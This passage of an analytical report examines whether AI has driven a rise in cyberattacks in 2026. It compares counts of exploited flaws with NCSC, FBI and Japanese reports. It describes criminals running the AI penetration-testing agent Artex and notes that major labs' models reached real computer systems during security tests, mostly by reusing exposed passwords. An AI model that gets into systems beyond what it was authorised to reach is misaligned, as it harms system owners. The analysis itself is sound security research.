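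The dates matter even more. The comparison with the 26 firms includes no flaws published after May, so its three-month counts cover attacks only up to about the end of August. British officials say the rise in AI-assisted attacks began in September.

The study also has no data on whether users installed the fixes. If a vendor fixes a flaw in two weeks but a hospital doesn't install the fix until six months later, the records still show a quick repair.

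### What the catalogues miss

CISA's catalogue concentrates on software that the US government uses. It lists 72% of the 13 firms' flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, but only 6% of the Chinese firms'. VulnCheck fills many of the gaps, but it still depends on someone noticing an attack and reporting it publicly. The 13 firms' own security teams notice some of the attacks, so better monitoring at Microsoft or Google could look like an increase in attacks on their products. Mosk found much the same pattern using only CISA's catalogue, which relies less on any one vendor.

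A more basic limitation is that both catalogues count flaws, not victims. A flaw gets one entry whether attackers use it against a single ministry or 100,000 shops. An attack in October 2026 that uses a flaw from 2021 adds nothing to the count of new flaws, and a break-in with a stolen password doesn't appear at all.

### How quickly do attackers use a new flaw?

Statistics on "time to exploit" are easy to misread because some describe all published flaws and others only the few that attackers use. One example is the 28.3% said to be exploited soon after publication, a figure people attribute to a 2026 report by the security firm Mandiant. It makes sense only as a share of exploited flaws, because attackers are known to have used about 1% of all published flaws within three months of publication.

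Mosk's counts show how much the choice matters. They cover about 103,000 flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, of which attackers are known to have exploited 1,624. Adding up the groups of firms gives these approximate shares:

| First public sign of an attack | Share of exploited flaws | Share of all flaws |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 43% | 0.7% |
| Within 90 days | 67% | 1.0% |
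| By 28 October 2026 | 100% | 1.6% |

Attackers were already using 43% of exploited flaws on the day those flaws became public. If a report gives this figure without saying that it covers only exploited flaws, readers could apply it to all flaws and overestimate the danger about sixtyfold.

A short time to exploit doesn't necessarily mean that attackers work fast, either. For the 13 firms, the median time from publication to the first sign of attack is zero days because more than half of their exploited flaws were zero-days, which attackers didn't learn about from the publication.

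Recent flaws can also make attackers seem faster than they are. Suppose attackers use one flaw ten days after publication and another after 200 days, an average of 105 days. If both flaws had become public two months ago, researchers would know of only the first attack and report an average of ten days. Any comparison of 2026 with earlier years has to track each flaw for the same length of time after publication, as Mosk does.

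To tell whether AI has shortened the time from a fix to an attack, researchers would need to study flaws that attackers first used after publication. Among the flaws the 13 firms disclosed in the months after the launch, Mosk found only five that attackers first used in the 90 days after publication, far too few to measure a change in speed. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment and the PHP2Shell case remain better evidence of how soon an attack can follow a fix, though neither gives an average time.

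### What officials have reported

Officials' descriptions changed during the autumn. In late September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, when the NCSC published its annual review, he wrote that experts still hadn't seen exploitation rise to match the large number of flaws being discovered. Three weeks later, the agency announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Security companies were also tracking a rise, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

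According to Martin, the NCSC attributed much of the rise to AI agents built for authorised security tests, which criminals run on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agent it saw most often was Artex. The agency said these agents don't give a typical attacker any new ability, but that they work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale.

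Criminals had been using Artex since at least August, according to an FBI alert from November reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Some intruders went from choosing a target to holding a powerful account in under three hours. That measures how fast they moved through a network, not how soon they exploit a newly published flaw. In South Korea, attackers took personal information about some 67,000 people from financial institutions. In another case, attackers who had compromised customers of a backup service tried to sign in to over 2,250 other organisations' accounts.

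Artex's developer took the code offline in October, but others had already copied it. By early November, researchers had found over 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers, so the count indicates how widely the tool has spread but not how many attacks it has been used in.

On 5 December the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that campaigns using AI had been hitting critical services around the world since at least October. (The title follows a presidential order to call AI "super intelligence".) Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks on federal, state and local bodies, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

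These warnings are good evidence that attackers now use AI agents widely, but weaker evidence of how much attacks have increased overall, because neither the British nor the American announcements include totals that can be compared with earlier months. If a gang that used to guess passwords with an ordinary script switches to an AI agent, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises while the total number of attacks stays the same.

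Japanese figures avoid this problem. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. AI may have played a part in many of the breaches. The number of separate attacks may have risen by less, since one break-in at a shared supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file reports. But an almost eightfold increase is hard to explain by multiple reports of the same break-in alone.

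### How both can be right

Attackers can get in through a newly found flaw, an old flaw left unpatched, or without any flaw, for example with a stolen password. Mosk's count of exploited flaws covers only new ones, and the official warnings are mostly about the other two routes.

The FBI describes attackers who try common passwords on many accounts, test stolen logins and look for carelessly configured systems. It says AI agents typically combine several small configuration mistakes until they control the whole system. Martin reports two examples from the NCSC, a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs, either of which an agent can find in minutes after it has gone unnoticed for years. Richard Horne's warning about long-tolerated vulnerabilities fits the second route, old flaws that owners never patched.

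Even the strongest models often use basic methods to get into systems. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests over the summer, most of them by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords.

Attacks could more than double without changing Mosk's count. As a hypothetical example, suppose a country suffers 1,000 break-ins a month, of which 140 use seven new flaws, 200 use old ones and 660 use none. If AI agents triple the last group, the total rises to 2,320, but attackers still exploit only seven new flaws. The count would also stay at seven if attackers used each of those flaws against ten times as many victims.

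The two sets of evidence also cover different things. Mosk measured attacks on flaws in the products of the 13 firms, which include some of the world's best-defended software makers. The officials describe break-ins at organisations of all kinds, many of which use those firms' products but have set them up badly or protected them with weak passwords. A bank can run a fully patched version of Windows and still lose its data because an employee reused a password.

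So far this supports Hutchins, and it gives defenders a reason not to put all their resources into finding new flaws. But none of the agencies has published a breakdown of the autumn's attacks by how the attackers got in, so nobody can say what share used a flaw that AI had just found.

That share could also be larger than it looks. Today's AI agents are easy to detect because they are noisy, but the NCSC warns that later ones may be built for stealth. Intruders who quietly use unknown flaws are the least likely to appear in the catalogues or the agencies' reports. A clearer answer on new flaws should come in early 2027. By the end of February, every flaw published through November will have been public for at least three months, long enough to repeat Mosk's count for the period when the reported attacks began to rise.
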